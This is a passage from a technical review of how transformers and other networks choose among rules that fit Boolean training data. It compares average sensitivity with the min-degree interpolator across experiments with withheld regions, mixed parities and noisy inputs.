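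That is reasonable, but a very crude learner would produce both results. Suppose it memorizes the training labels and gives every unseen string the same label. An edge then has different labels at its ends only if exactly one end is a training string with the opposite label. The table gives the normalized sensitivity this learner would have on a typical draw, along with a lower bound that applies to every possible completion:

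| Training strings out of 1,024 | Unseen labels chosen by coin toss | Same label for every unseen string | Lower bound for any completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The lower bound on sensitivity has two parts. Half of the edges between training strings join different labels, however the unseen strings are labelled. An unseen string whose labelled neighbours are split between the two labels must also differ from at least the smaller group of them. The bound ignores edges between two unseen strings, so the true minimum is probably higher.

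Cutting the training set from 512 strings to 128 lowers the crude learner's sensitivity from 0.38 to 0.12, even though it treats unseen strings the same way. A larger gap on smaller training sets is therefore not evidence of a stronger preference. Measuring the preference would require comparing the transformers with the original random function, with completions like the crude learner's, and with the least sensitive completion of each training set. Hahn and Rofin's default settings also included weight decay, which may itself favour smoother completions.

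To link the completions to sharpness, the researchers trained new transformers on either the original random functions or the completed ones, with five new networks for each completed function. They trained every network on all 1,024 labels so that the two kinds of function could be compared fairly. The networks fitted to the completed functions reached flatter minima than those fitted to the random functions. The result was almost the same when the researchers measured sharpness only on the original training strings.

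This fits the idea that transformers complete functions in ways that allow flat minima. But the completed functions differ from the random ones in more than sensitivity. A transformer produced them, so they may be easy for another transformer of the same design to represent for other reasons. A useful control would fit transformers to functions with the same average sensitivity from another source, such as the crude learner above. If sensitivity explains the flatness, the minima for these functions should be about as flat as those for the completed functions.

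### The order in which sensitivity rises

Bhattamishra and colleagues saw sensitivity rise during training on sparse functions too, including sparse parities, and concluded that networks learn simpler patterns first. Transformers trained on text learn in a similar order. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built copies of a text dataset that preserve only the interactions among up to a chosen number of words. The networks' error on interactions among few words stopped improving while they were still learning interactions among many.

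*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks trained on natural data learn simple patterns first because those patterns are the most frequent.

When the strings and their labels are both random, the data do not favor small parities. With 1,000 coin-toss labels, the chance correlation between a parity and the labels is typically about 0.03 in size, whether the parity involves one bit or 20. A 40-bit string has only 40 single-bit parities but about 138 billion 20-bit parities, so the strongest chance correlations almost certainly belong to large parities. If a network still learns the small ones first, the data do not explain why.

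The starting point may explain part of the rise, however, because both architectures already have low sensitivity under Xavier initialization. Almost any practical way of fitting an even mix of labels will then raise sensitivity. Starting from a highly sensitive network would be a stronger test, since its sensitivity could rise or fall.

### Why the first rule learned need not be the last

Even if networks reliably learned low-sensitivity functions before high-sensitivity ones, that order would not determine which rule a network ends up with. LSTMs follow the same order as transformers but finish at much higher sensitivity. Also, the functions a network computes early in training still mislabel some examples, and this error pushes the network toward other functions. A choice between two consistent rules involves no such error, because both rules fit every example.

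Some transformers trained on sparse parity with noisy labels learned the true rule but later memorized the wrong labels too. The true rule did not fit the whole training set, so memorizing those labels could still reduce the training loss.

When two rules both fit, they may not be learned one after the other at all. Take again the two-bit data in which x₁ is +1 in every training example and the label is x₂, and consider a simple model with the output

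a·x₂ + b·x₁x₂

On the training data, where x₁ = 1, the output a·x₂ + b·x₁x₂ equals (a + b)·x₂, so the squared error is (1 − a − b)². Both weights start at 0 and increase in response to the same error. Suppose a learns three times as fast as b. Then a is three times b throughout training, which stops at a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The model therefore learns x₂ and x₁x₂ together, with no stage at which it has learned only x₂. On the unseen strings, where x₁ = −1, the output is (a − b)·x₂ = 0.5·x₂, so after thresholding the model follows x₂.

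This model follows whichever rule's weight grows faster, so it would follow x₁x₂ instead of x₂ if b were the faster weight. It therefore prefers the less sensitive rule only if training increases that rule's weight faster. The kernel result for very wide transformers does not show that this happens for x₂ and x₁x₂.

Training can also undo an early advantage. Suppose we add a small penalty on a² + b² to the error and keep training after the model fits the examples. For a given sum of a and b, the penalty is smallest when they are equal, so both weights drift towards 1/2. The output on the unseen strings then approaches 0, and the model no longer favours either rule, even though it strongly favoured x₂ when the error first reached zero. Real transformers have many more parameters and may not behave like this, but the example shows that a model can learn one rule faster without favouring it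 at the end of training.

Noise in the inputs can permanently keep a network on a simple rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the training strings. They found that transformers often failed to recover the rule that generated the labels, especially when a less sensitive rule was the best predictor on the noisy data.

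## Choosing between rules when part of the input space is never seen

A small training set with random labels leaves far too many completions to list. Abbe and colleagues designed a more direct test, published in 2023 and extended in 2024. They choose a simple target function, withhold one region of the input space, and train a network on the rest. The rules that fit the training data then differ in known ways, and the network's outputs in the withheld region show which rule it has adopted.

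### How a withheld region creates rival rules

Take the parity x₀x₁, with the bits numbered from 0, and withhold every string in which both bits are −1. At least one of the two is then +1 in every training string, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is always 0. Multiplying this out gives x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1 on all the training data. A rule that uses a parity of two bits and a rule that uses only single bits and a constant therefore fit equally well, and so does any blend of them:

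a·x₀x₁ + (1 − a)·(x₀ + x₁ − 1)

On the withheld strings, the blend outputs 4a − 3, which is +1 for the target (a = 1) and −3 for the min-degree interpolator (a = 0). The learned function's Fourier weight on x₀x₁ is also a. Abbe and colleagues measure this weight over all strings and call it the leakage.

Their main experiments use strings of 15 bits, short enough to train on every string outside the withheld region. The transformer is an encoder with 12 layers and learned position vectors, trained to minimize the squared error. They trained it ten times on each of three targets:

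| Target | Withheld strings | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted pairs: x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 (half of all strings) | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ |
| Two-bit parity: x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 (a quarter) | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| Cyclic triples: x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 (an eighth) | the same sum with x₀x₁x₂ replaced by x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 |

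For the weighted pairs, x₀x₁x₂ is +1 throughout training, so each product of two bits equals the third bit. The cyclic sum tests whether the network tends to learn a symmetric rule, because shifting all the bits around the circle leaves the target unchanged but changes the min-degree interpolator.

The averaged results were very close to the min-degree interpolator for all three targets, with weights near 0 on the parities that smaller ones could replace. For the cyclic triples, the replacement for x₀x₁x₂ equals 7 on the withheld strings, where the original equals −1. The squared difference is 64, and an eighth of the strings are withheld, so the min-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of 8 over all strings. The transformers' error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across runs.

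The same team then trained on 32,768 sampled 40-bit strings. When the target was the majority of three bits, two of which were never both −1 in training, the transformer again learned the min-degree interpolator with small leakage. The team also ran the two-bit example from the first section on 16-bit strings, with one bit of a two-bit parity fixed at +1 in training. The ordinary encoder's leakage was negligible wherever the two bits were in the string.

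### Why a simpler model prefers small parities

Abbe and colleagues prove their main theorem for the random-features model, and they have no proof for transformers. The model is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. For inputs of d bits, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each hidden unit computes a random function of the string. Its squared Fourier weights have a bounded sum, and by symmetry all parities of the same size get equal shares on average. There are about dᵏ parities of size k (ignoring constant factors), so each receives an expected squared weight of order d^(−k).
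2. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero ends at the interpolator whose output weights have the smallest sum of squares.
3. If the number of hidden units is very large, the sum of squares needed to compute a function with Fourier weights w(S) is of order Σ d^|S| · w(S)².
4. As d grows, a fixed amount of weight on a large parity costs more than any fixed combination of smaller parities that could replace it. The cheapest interpolator therefore approaches the one with the lowest degree profile.

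The theorem requires the target to depend on a fixed number of bits while d grows. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends this theory to non-Boolean inputs.

The penalty in step 3 resembles average sensitivity, which is Σ |S| · w(S)². Both add up squared weights and penalize larger parities more. At 15 bits, the penalty for x₀x₁ is about 15 times that for x₀ in the random-features model, but only twice that for x₀ under average sensitivity. If the random-features penalties are exactly 1, d and d² for sizes 0, 1 and 2, the blend with the lowest penalty for the two-bit parity has a leakage of 0.12 at 15 bits and 0.05 at 40. Minimizing average sensitivity gives a leakage of 1/2 at any length.

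The random-features model leaked less at 40 bits than at 15. The transformer's leakage stayed about the same, which suggests that its preference for small parities has a different source.

The activation function also matters. With ReLU units, the random-features model gives a parity of three bits no advantage over one of four. Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ fixed at +1. With a polynomial activation, the model learned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅, as the theorem predicts. With ReLU, it also learned x₁x₂ but split the other term equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. Similarly, the ordering of parities in very wide transformers doesn't compare even sizes with odd ones.

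Two more theorems cover linear networks trained on data in which one input bit never changes. The network could use that bit as a constant, but if the initial weights are small, it learns its ordinary constant term first and gives the frozen bit almost no weight. Here the degree profile and average sensitivity both favor the constant, because its degree and sensitivity are 0 and those of a single bit are 1.

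### What average sensitivity predicts instead

Abbe and colleagues did not compare their results with average sensitivity, but we can make the comparison from the definitions. A rule that minimizes average sensitivity must give each withheld string the average of the rule's outputs on the neighbouring strings, because otherwise moving that output towards the average would reduce the sum of squared changes.

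For the two-bit parity, flipping x₀ or x₁ in a withheld string gives a training string labelled −1, and flipping any other bit gives another withheld string. An output of −1 on the whole withheld region, which is the blend with a = 1/2, therefore satisfies the condition.

The min-degree interpolator instead extrapolates from the training data, where changing one of the two bits from +1 to −1 lowers the output from 1 to −1. When both bits are −1, it subtracts another 2 and outputs −3.

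The same calculation for all three targets gives these average sensitivities:

| Target | Sensitivity of the target | Lowest possible | Min-degree interpolator | Share of the replaceable parities kept by the least sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted pairs | 9.63 | 3.21 | 4.81 | 1/3 |
| Two-bit parity | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Cyclic triples | 45 | 40.2 | 51 | 3/4 |

The transformers kept almost none of these parities, so they did not minimize average sensitivity on any of the targets. On the weighted pairs, they did adopt a rule half as sensitive as the target, but on the two-bit parity they learned a rule exactly as sensitive as the target, although one half as sensitive was available.

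Average sensitivity predicts the learned rule worst on the cyclic triples. The transformers replaced x₀x₁x₂ with three pairs, three single bits and a constant, which raises that term's contribution to average sensitivity from 3 to 9, so they moved to a rule more sensitive than the target. The observed mean squared error of 8.14 confirms this, since the least sensitive rule would have an error of about 1.6.

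### Rescaling the outputs or taking their signs

The comparison arguably penalizes the min-degree interpolator for its large outputs, since doubling a function's outputs quadruples its average sensitivity without making its shape more complex. Dividing average sensitivity by the variance of the outputs corrects for this. For the two-bit parity, the ratio is 2 for the target, 1.33 for the least sensitive rule and 1 for the min-degree interpolator. No rule can have a ratio below 1, because the ratio is the average size of the rule's non-constant parities, each counted in proportion to its squared weight. The min-degree interpolator also has a ratio of 1 on the weighted pairs.

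But this correction fails on the cyclic triples. The min-degree interpolator has a ratio of 2.55, which is below the target's 3 but is not the minimum. A rule that makes the replaced term equal 15 on the withheld strings, instead of 7, has even larger outputs and a ratio of only 2.08. Dividing by the variance favors rules with extreme values in the withheld region, but the transformers' error shows that their outputs did not go beyond the min-degree values.

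Another reply is that only the signs of the outputs matter. On the two-bit parity, −1 and −3 give the same label, and the resulting Boolean function has sensitivity 1, while the target has sensitivity 2. Kövér and colleagues also apply a threshold to a transformer's output, so the two values are equivalent in their theory if both clear the margin.

The signs are less useful for the weighted pairs. The least sensitive real-valued rule and the min-degree interpolator again agree in sign with each other everywhere, and both have the opposite sign to the target on the withheld strings. But after thresholding, the target and the min-degree interpolator both have an average sensitivity of 1.5, so average sensitivity computed on the labels gives no reason to prefer the rule the transformers learned over the target. Labelling every withheld string +1 would give a lower average sensitivity of 0.75.

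The theory of sharp minima also does not predict which rule a transformer will choose. Hahn and Rofin assume outputs between −1 and 1, but the min-degree interpolator for x₀x₁ can output −3. Rescaling the outputs would fix that, but their lower bound on sharpness would still tend to zero for both rules, as it does for any rule that depends on a fixed number of bits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh come closer with an upper bound on sharpness that grows with the number of parities times the cube of the degree. For the two-bit parity, that product is 8 for the target and 3 for the min-degree interpolator, counting its constant term as a parity. For the cyclic triples, the min-degree interpolator needs 21 parities. Lintilhac and Shaikh's construction doesn't cover this rule because it allows at most as many parities as there are input positions, which is 15 here.

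### Smaller transformers give a different answer

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained smaller transformers on the same tasks, with four layers and five runs per task. On the two-bit parity, every run labelled all the training strings correctly and all the withheld strings incorrectly. They describe this as convergence to the min-degree interpolator, but the reported error does not support that. Both the min-degree interpolator and the least sensitive rule mislabel every withheld string, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The mean squared error can:

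| Task | Measured error | Min-degree interpolator | Least sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity, all strings | 1.41 | 4 | 1 |
| Majority of three bits, all strings | 0.35 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Weighted pairs, withheld strings only | 14.98 | 19.25 | 8.56 |

An error of 1.41 corresponds to a leakage of about 0.41, which is much closer to 1/2, the value that minimizes average sensitivity, than to 0. On the weighted pairs, the error corresponds to keeping about 12 percent of the replaceable parities, which is closer to the min-degree interpolator. The smaller transformers also failed to fit all the training strings for the cyclic triples, so that result is not evidence of which consistent rule they tend to learn.

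For majority, accuracy on the withheld strings averaged 60 percent across five runs with a standard deviation of 22, as it would if four runs scored near 50 percent and one near 100. Both candidate rules score exactly 50 percent, so one run probably learned something close to true majority while the other four followed one of the candidates or a blend. If that one run had almost no error, leaving it out would raise the average error to about 0.43, which is still closer to the least sensitive rule.

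The two teams got conflicting results for the two-bit parity, and no experiment has isolated the cause. Ma and colleagues used 4 layers instead of 12 and lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 during training. Abbe and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and stopped training early when it risked becoming unstable. They had also found that higher learning rates increase leakage in ordinary feedforward networks, but they did not report the same test for transformers.

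Ma and colleagues then changed the architecture to make the network adopt the target. They added a learnable term to the attention scores, initialized so that x₀ and x₁ could attend only to each other. All five runs labelled every withheld string correctly when this initial setting was strong enough, but all five failed when it was weaker. Random and neutral initial settings also left accuracy at 0, so the extra parameters alone did not help.

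When the team instead built the same attention pattern into the initial query and key matrices, which produce the attention scores, training erased it and accuracy stayed at 0. So a transformer can adopt x₀x₁, the more sensitive rule, when its architecture favours the interaction, but choosing the attention pattern required knowing which two bits mattered.

### Where the min-degree preference weakens

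Causal attention, in which each position sees only earlier ones, can change the adopted rule. Abbe and colleagues tested it on 16-bit strings with a two-bit parity as the target and one of its bits fixed at +1. They trained networks with and without position vectors. These are the average leakages over ten runs:

| Target | Bit fixed at +1 | Leakage without position vectors | Leakage with position vectors |
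|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In the three remaining cases, leakage was at most 0.02 with either design, so these cases are clean comparisons between a rule of sensitivity 1 and a rule of sensitivity 2. If the fixed bit becomes −1, a network with leakage a outputs (1 − 2a) times the other bit. This factor is negative at a = 0.55, so the averaged network follows x₀x₁, the more sensitive rule, while at a = 0.47 it barely follows the less sensitive rule.

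The least sensitive blend has a leakage of 1/3 in every row, so average sensitivity does not predict these differences. Under causal attention, which treats positions unequally, the adopted rule depends on where the relevant bits are. Neither average sensitivity nor the degree profile takes position into account.

The preference for the less sensitive rule can also disappear when the target uses nearly all the input bits. Abbe and colleagues fixed x₀ at +1 and trained transformers on x₀x₁x₂x₃. With only those four bits in the input, the transformer almost recovered the target, even though x₁x₂x₃ also fits and has sensitivity 3 instead of 4. When they added a few irrelevant bits, the weight on the four-bit parity fell rapidly and the network learned x₁x₂x₃. The two-bit parity whose bits were never both −1 in training showed no such change, and its leakage was small even on short inputs.

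*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) contains a counterexample to the min-degree prediction that average sensitivity predicts correctly. The target is the AND of 20 bits. Half of the training examples are the string of all ones, and the rest have a single zero among the first 15 bits. The last five bits are always 1 in training, so the min-degree interpolator ignores them. A transformer with causal attention still correctly labelled every test string whose only zero was among those last five bits.

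The 2023 paper attributes this to program length. In a language designed to match transformer operations, a short program can search the whole string for a zero, but ignoring the last five positions takes extra instructions.

Average sensitivity leads to the same prediction. The AND of all 20 bits has an average sensitivity about 24 times lower than the AND of the first 15, and the lowest of any Boolean function that fits the training data. Any such function must give the all-ones string a different label from its 15 neighbours that contain a zero among the first 15 bits. Labelling only the all-ones string 1 cuts 20 edges of the cube, and every other labelling that meets this condition cuts at least 38.

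Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case because every input bit is relevant to the target. The training set is also unusual, with only 16 different strings out of more than a million possible ones. Even so, the case shows that the degree profile is not always a better predictor than average sensitivity.

Other architectures have a weaker min-degree preference. Feedforward networks with four hidden layers, and very wide two-layer networks in the mean-field scaling, kept part of the replaceable parities on all three main targets. For a feedforward network learning the two-bit parity, leakage rose with the learning rate but stayed below 0.5 at every rate that allowed stable training. More leakage means a weaker preference for low degree, but it also lowers the learned rule's average sensitivity until leakage reaches 0.5.

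An extra penalty can push a transformer towards symmetric rules. For the cyclic triples, Abbe and colleagues penalized a transformer whenever shuffling the bits of a random string changed its output. It then recovered most of the missing x₀x₁x₂ term, and the error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. Shuffled strings can fall in the withheld region, so this training gives the network information about its outputs there, but no labels. The target function would also be penalized, because rotating the bits leaves it unchanged but some other shuffles do not. An explicit preference can therefore override the implicit one, but this experiment does not show what transformers prefer without the penalty.

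### Parity trained on strings with few −1s

Withholding all strings with more than r bits equal to −1 makes the same design a test of length generalization, where the number of −1s represents length. The smallest case is two-bit parity with r = 1.

Any r + 1 bits in a training string include at least one +1. The product of (xᵢ − 1) over those bits is therefore 0, and multiplying it out replaces a parity of r + 1 bits by smaller ones. Repeating this reduces any function to degree r or less. Abbe and colleagues prove that the result is unique. For full parity it depends only on s, the number of −1s in the string:

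1 − 2·C(s,1) + 4·C(s,2) − … + (−2)ʳ·C(s,r)

Here C(s,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from s. For s up to r, the formula equals (−1)ˢ, the correct parity. For larger s, its values grow rapidly. With 15 bits and r = 6, for example, it outputs 127 on strings with seven −1s and 242,815 on the string of all −1s. Its average sensitivity is far above parity's 15.

Minimizing average sensitivity gives a much simpler rule. The only training strings next to the withheld region have exactly r entries equal to −1, and all of them have the label (−1)ʳ. Giving every withheld string this value satisfies the averaging condition, so the least sensitive rule is constant across the withheld region.

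The two rules' outputs differ enormously but their labels always agree, so only the size of a network's outputs could show which rule it had learned. The min-degree formula is a polynomial of degree r in s, and it changes sign r times between s = 0 and s = r. These sign changes account for all its roots, so it keeps the sign (−1)ʳ for every larger s. With r = 6, both rules label all withheld strings +1, which is right when the number of −1s is even and wrong when it is odd.

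Abbe and colleagues ran this experiment with a feedforward network on 15 bits, not with a transformer. They trained it with r from 6 to 10 and also on all the strings. With smaller r, the network placed less weight on the full parity and more on small parities.

Two papers measure transformers' accuracy on strings with numbers of ones not seen in training. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) reports training on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones and testing on strings with 1 to 30. The transformers had difficulty outside the training range, although the string length never changed. *ALTA* (2024) separates length from the number of ones differently, by training on strings of up to 20 bits and testing on strings of 21 to 40. Transformers generalized to some longer strings but not to strings with more ones than they had seen in training.

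Both rules predict these failures, but a network that guessed at random outside its training range would fail too. Accuracy for each number of ones would be more informative, because under either rule it should alternate between 100 and 0 percent as the number of ones increases beyond the training range.

Abbe and colleagues also used the low-degree preference to make parity easier to learn. They trained a feedforward network first on strings with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on, so each stage added slightly larger parities to what the network already computed. The network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, but without the stages it failed even with 100,000 examples.

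## Two rules in one dataset: mixed labels and noisy inputs

In the experiments with withheld regions, the rival rules fit every training example. In most datasets, however, one rule may fit some examples and another the rest, or random errors may keep every rule from fitting perfectly. Training then favours whichever rule makes fewer errors, and an experiment has to separate that effect from a preference for low sensitivity.

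### Full parity on one half, sparse parity on the other

In 2022 Bhattamishra and colleagues built a dataset called Mixed Parity from 15,000 strings of 30 bits. If the first bit is 1, the label is the parity of all the bits. If the first bit is 0, the label is the parity of four fixed bits. Each rule therefore governs half of the examples. They trained transformers and LSTMs of the same size (two layers, width 64) at a range of learning rates:

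| Architecture | Training accuracy | New strings governed by full parity | New strings governed by 4-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about 75% | 50% | near 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | near 100% | 50% |

The transformers scored 75 percent, which is what a network gets if it labels the sparse half correctly and guesses on the other half. The LSTMs learned full parity and memorized the labels of the sparse half.

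The two rules do not compete in this dataset. The first bit determines which one applies, so a single function, with an average sensitivity of about 17, fits both halves of the data. The transformers failed to learn half of this function. That is different from choosing the less sensitive of two adequate rules, although the results look like a clear choice of that rule by transformers and of the more sensitive one by LSTMs.

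On strings of more than 20 bits, transformers struggle with full parity even when it is the only rule to learn, and LSTMs struggle with sparse parity in the same way. Each architecture therefore learned the rule that was easier for it anyway, so the result reflects ability at least as much as preference.

The accuracies also don't show what the transformers compute when the first bit is 1. A network that ignored the first bit and applied the 4-bit parity everywhere would score 50 percent on those inputs, which are labeled by the full parity, because the two parities are uncorrelated. By the 4-bit rule, a quarter of all the training labels are wrong, and transformers had already learned sparse parity with up to 20 percent wrong labels. Mixed Parity may therefore be another case of robustness to label noise.

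For a fair test, one could train the network on strings of at most 20 bits where the two parities agree, then check which parity it follows where they disagree.

### How flipped input bits change the best rule

Peters and colleagues put the errors in the inputs instead of the labels. They draw a clean string, label it with the true rule, and then flip each of its bits independently with probability p. The network trains on the noisy string and the original label. They then test it on clean strings to see whether it has learned the true rule.

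The difficulty is that the true rule may not be the best way to predict labels from flipped strings. Take the AND of two bits and a flip rate of 0.3:

| Noisy string | Probability that the label is 1 | Error of AND | Error of "always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 or 01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The label is 1 only if the clean string was 11. When the noisy string is 11, the probability that neither bit flipped is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 0 is the slightly better guess. Over all four strings, AND has an error of 0.255 and an average sensitivity of 1, while "always 0" has an error of 0.25 and an average sensitivity of 0. AND is the better predictor when the flip rate is below about 0.293, the rate at which the probability of no flip is one half.

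The same calculation works for any function through its Fourier expansion. The average label, given a noisy string, has the same parities as the true rule, but noise multiplies the weight of each parity of size k by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. The best predictor is the sign of the resulting sum. With bits written as ±1, where −1 stands for a one, AND is

½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

and at p = 0.3 this becomes

0.5 + 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.08x₁x₂

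When both bits are −1, the sum is 0.02. The sign is positive, so the best guess is 0 even there.

Noise shrinks the large parities most, and those parities contribute most to average sensitivity. The best predictor is therefore usually less sensitive than the true rule. Peters and colleagues derive how much less for a random function of many bits. Its normalized sensitivity is about 0.5, while that of its best noisy predictor is

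(1/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²))

This gives 0.43 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 0.34 at 20 percent and 0.24 at 30 percent. The team checked all functions of up to four bits and several million random functions of five to eight bits, and found none whose best noisy predictor was more sensitive than the true rule. Exceptions do exist, such as a weighted vote of six bits at a flip rate of 40 percent.

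### Parity and odd majority have no simpler rival

Some rules remain the best predictor at any flip rate p below one half. Nir Weinberger and Ofer Shayevitz showed in 2018 that this is true of parity and of majority on an odd number of bits. It holds for parity because an even number of flips leaves the parity unchanged, and the probability of an even number of flips among k bits is (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ)/2, which is always above one half. For a 4-bit parity at a flip rate of 10 percent, this probability is 0.70, so noise in the inputs has the same effect as wrong labels on 30 percent of the examples.

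Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on these functions at each flip rate, with random hyperparameters. The targets included the majority of five bits among 20 or 40 and of three bits among 50, with 2,000 training strings. At modest flip rates, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy the noise allows. On sparse parity (20,4), many runs of both architectures failed, but only transformers learned the rule from noisy inputs with any regularity.

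These successes are weak evidence about which of two rules a transformer adopts, because the data favour the true one. They do show that input noise alone does not stop a transformer from learning a rule.

### Random juntas and an error gap that grows with the sensitivity gap

Peters and colleagues next drew 3,200 random juntas that depend on five to seven bits of a 10-bit string. For each function, they trained a transformer on 5,000 noisy strings, with flip rates between 0 and 30 percent. Most transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings, with little overfitting, but did poorly on clean strings. They recovered the true rule only when it was about as sensitive as the best noisy predictor and had about the same error. They did worse as the difference in sensitivity grew.

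Difficulty learning the true rule is an unlikely explanation. Before adding noise, the team discarded hyperparameter ranges that regularly failed on clean data, until at least 70 percent of networks learned the clean function.

But minimizing error could also explain the result, without any preference for low sensitivity. The difference in error grows with the difference in sensitivity, and any learner that minimizes error will switch from the true rule to another once the other predicts the noisy data better. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

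The error gap and the sensitivity gap grow together because noise can cause more errors in more sensitive rules. The true rule errs on a noisy string only when the flips change its output, which happens with probability at most p times its average sensitivity. The training loss itself therefore favours less sensitive rules. Comparing juntas with the same error gap but different sensitivity gaps would help to separate the effects of error and sensitivity.

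### A trap built from two nearly equal predictors

To remove the confound, the team searched for a true rule whose best noisy predictor has almost the same error as the rule itself but lower sensitivity. They considered functions of four to eight bits that depend only on the number of ones, at flip rates from 20 to 30 percent. They also sampled training and validation sets until they found one on which the true rule's accuracy was close to the best achievable.

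The function they chose depends on eight bits of a 14-bit string and returns 1 if exactly three or four of the eight are ones. The flip rate is 20 percent. From the definitions, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Output is 1 for | Error on noisy strings | Average sensitivity | Accuracy on clean strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 ones (true rule) | 0.380 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 2, 3 or 4 ones (best noisy predictor) | 0.376 | 2.63 | 89% |
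| at most 4 ones | 0.388 | 2.19 | 86% |

The first two rules differ only on strings with exactly two ones. When a noisy string has two ones, the clean string had three or four with probability 0.518, so 1 is a slightly better guess than 0. The best noisy predictor is less sensitive than the true rule by a quarter, though Peters and colleagues describe it as far less sensitive.

Transformers moved towards the best noisy predictor and did not learn the true rule, although a few of the 19 runs came much closer to it than the others. LSTMs instead memorized their training data, and on new noisy strings they did no better than a lookup table of the training examples.

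This is better evidence than the juntas, because the difference in error is only 0.4 percentage points. But the less sensitive rule, the one for two to four ones, still has the lower error, so a learner with no preference and unlimited data would also adopt it. In a random training set of 10,000 strings, about 1,100 have exactly two ones among the relevant bits, and the true rule would fit these better by chance only about one time in eight. The researchers also report each network at the epoch with its best accuracy on noisy validation strings, a choice that again slightly favours the less sensitive rule.

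Many of the networks probably computed neither rule exactly. Most runs scored between about 50 and 60 percent on noisy validation strings, while either rule should score about 62 percent. Accuracy in that range cannot show which rule a network learned, so the conclusion depends on the networks' sensitivity and their errors on clean strings.

A slightly lower flip rate would give a cleaner test. The two rules have the same error at a flip rate of about 17.6 percent, and just below that rate the true rule predicts better. If, at 17 percent, transformers still adopted the rule for two to four ones, lower error could not be the reason.

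### Rewarding sensitivity in the loss

Peters and colleagues then tried to counteract the preference directly. They added a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss − λ · (estimated average sensitivity of the network)

Because training minimizes the total, the minus sign rewards sensitive functions. In their abstract at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Peters and colleagues wrongly describe the term as a penalty on highly sensitive solutions. In the method section, the term penalizes low sensitivity. Only that version could help here, since the true rule is the more sensitive one.

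With λ near 1, most transformers ended close to the true rule, but only a narrow range of λ values worked. The same architecture can therefore reach the true rule when trained on the same noisy data, which means neither the noise nor the size of the network prevents it.

The effect of the sensitivity reward is weaker evidence about why transformers missed the rule, because the reward would also redirect a learner with no preference between the two rules. Their errors are nearly equal, so even a modest reward for sensitivity determines which one the learner adopts. A stronger demonstration would use a true rule, such as the weighted vote of six bits, that is less sensitive than its best noisy predictor. If transformers did not adopt the more sensitive predictor despite its lower error, something other than the loss would have to be the cause.

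### Even-sized majority, where the reward does not help

The reward failed on the majority of four bits among 30, at a flip rate of 32 percent. Majority on an even number of bits needs a convention for ties, and the team counted a tie as 1. The label is then 1 on 11 of the 16 patterns, and this imbalance gives simpler rules an advantage on noisy strings:

| Output is 1 for | Error on noisy strings | Average sensitivity | Accuracy on clean strings |
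|---|---|---|---|
| at least 2 ones (true rule) | 0.320 | 1.5 | 100% |
| at least 1 one (OR) | 0.298 | 0.5 | 75% |
| every string | 0.313 | 0 | 69% |

The true rule does worse than a network that ignores its input. Its error is 2.2 percentage points higher than the best predictor's, more than five times the gap in the trap function.

Transformers approached the best noisy accuracy and did not learn the true rule at any of the many values of λ tested. LSTMs also came close to the less sensitive predictor here, and the transformers' usual advantage over them almost disappeared. When both architectures learn a simpler rule because it predicts better, we can infer little about how their biases differ.

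Transformers learned five-bit majority from noisy inputs but failed on four-bit majority, even though five-bit majority has the higher average sensitivity, at 1.875. Whether they learn the true rule under input noise depends on whether another function predicts the labels better from the noisy inputs, and the true rule's sensitivity alone does not determine that.

### A simple rule that is right most of the time

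Errors can also affect just one of the two rules. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied datasets in which a "core" feature always gives the label and a simpler "spurious" feature agrees with it in a fraction r of examples. Each feature is a Boolean function of its own set of bits. In one set-up, the core feature is a parity of ten bits, the spurious feature is a parity of four, and r = 0.9. They trained feedforward networks, mostly with two layers and 100 units, using stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples.

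The network first learned the less sensitive rule, the 4-bit parity, and later the core feature, the 10-bit parity. Even at r = 0.99, it eventually followed the core feature perfectly, because the remaining 1 percent of examples still produced an error that only the core feature could remove.

The spurious feature greatly slowed this second stage. The team's explanation assumes that one part of the network already makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, while the rest outputs almost nothing:

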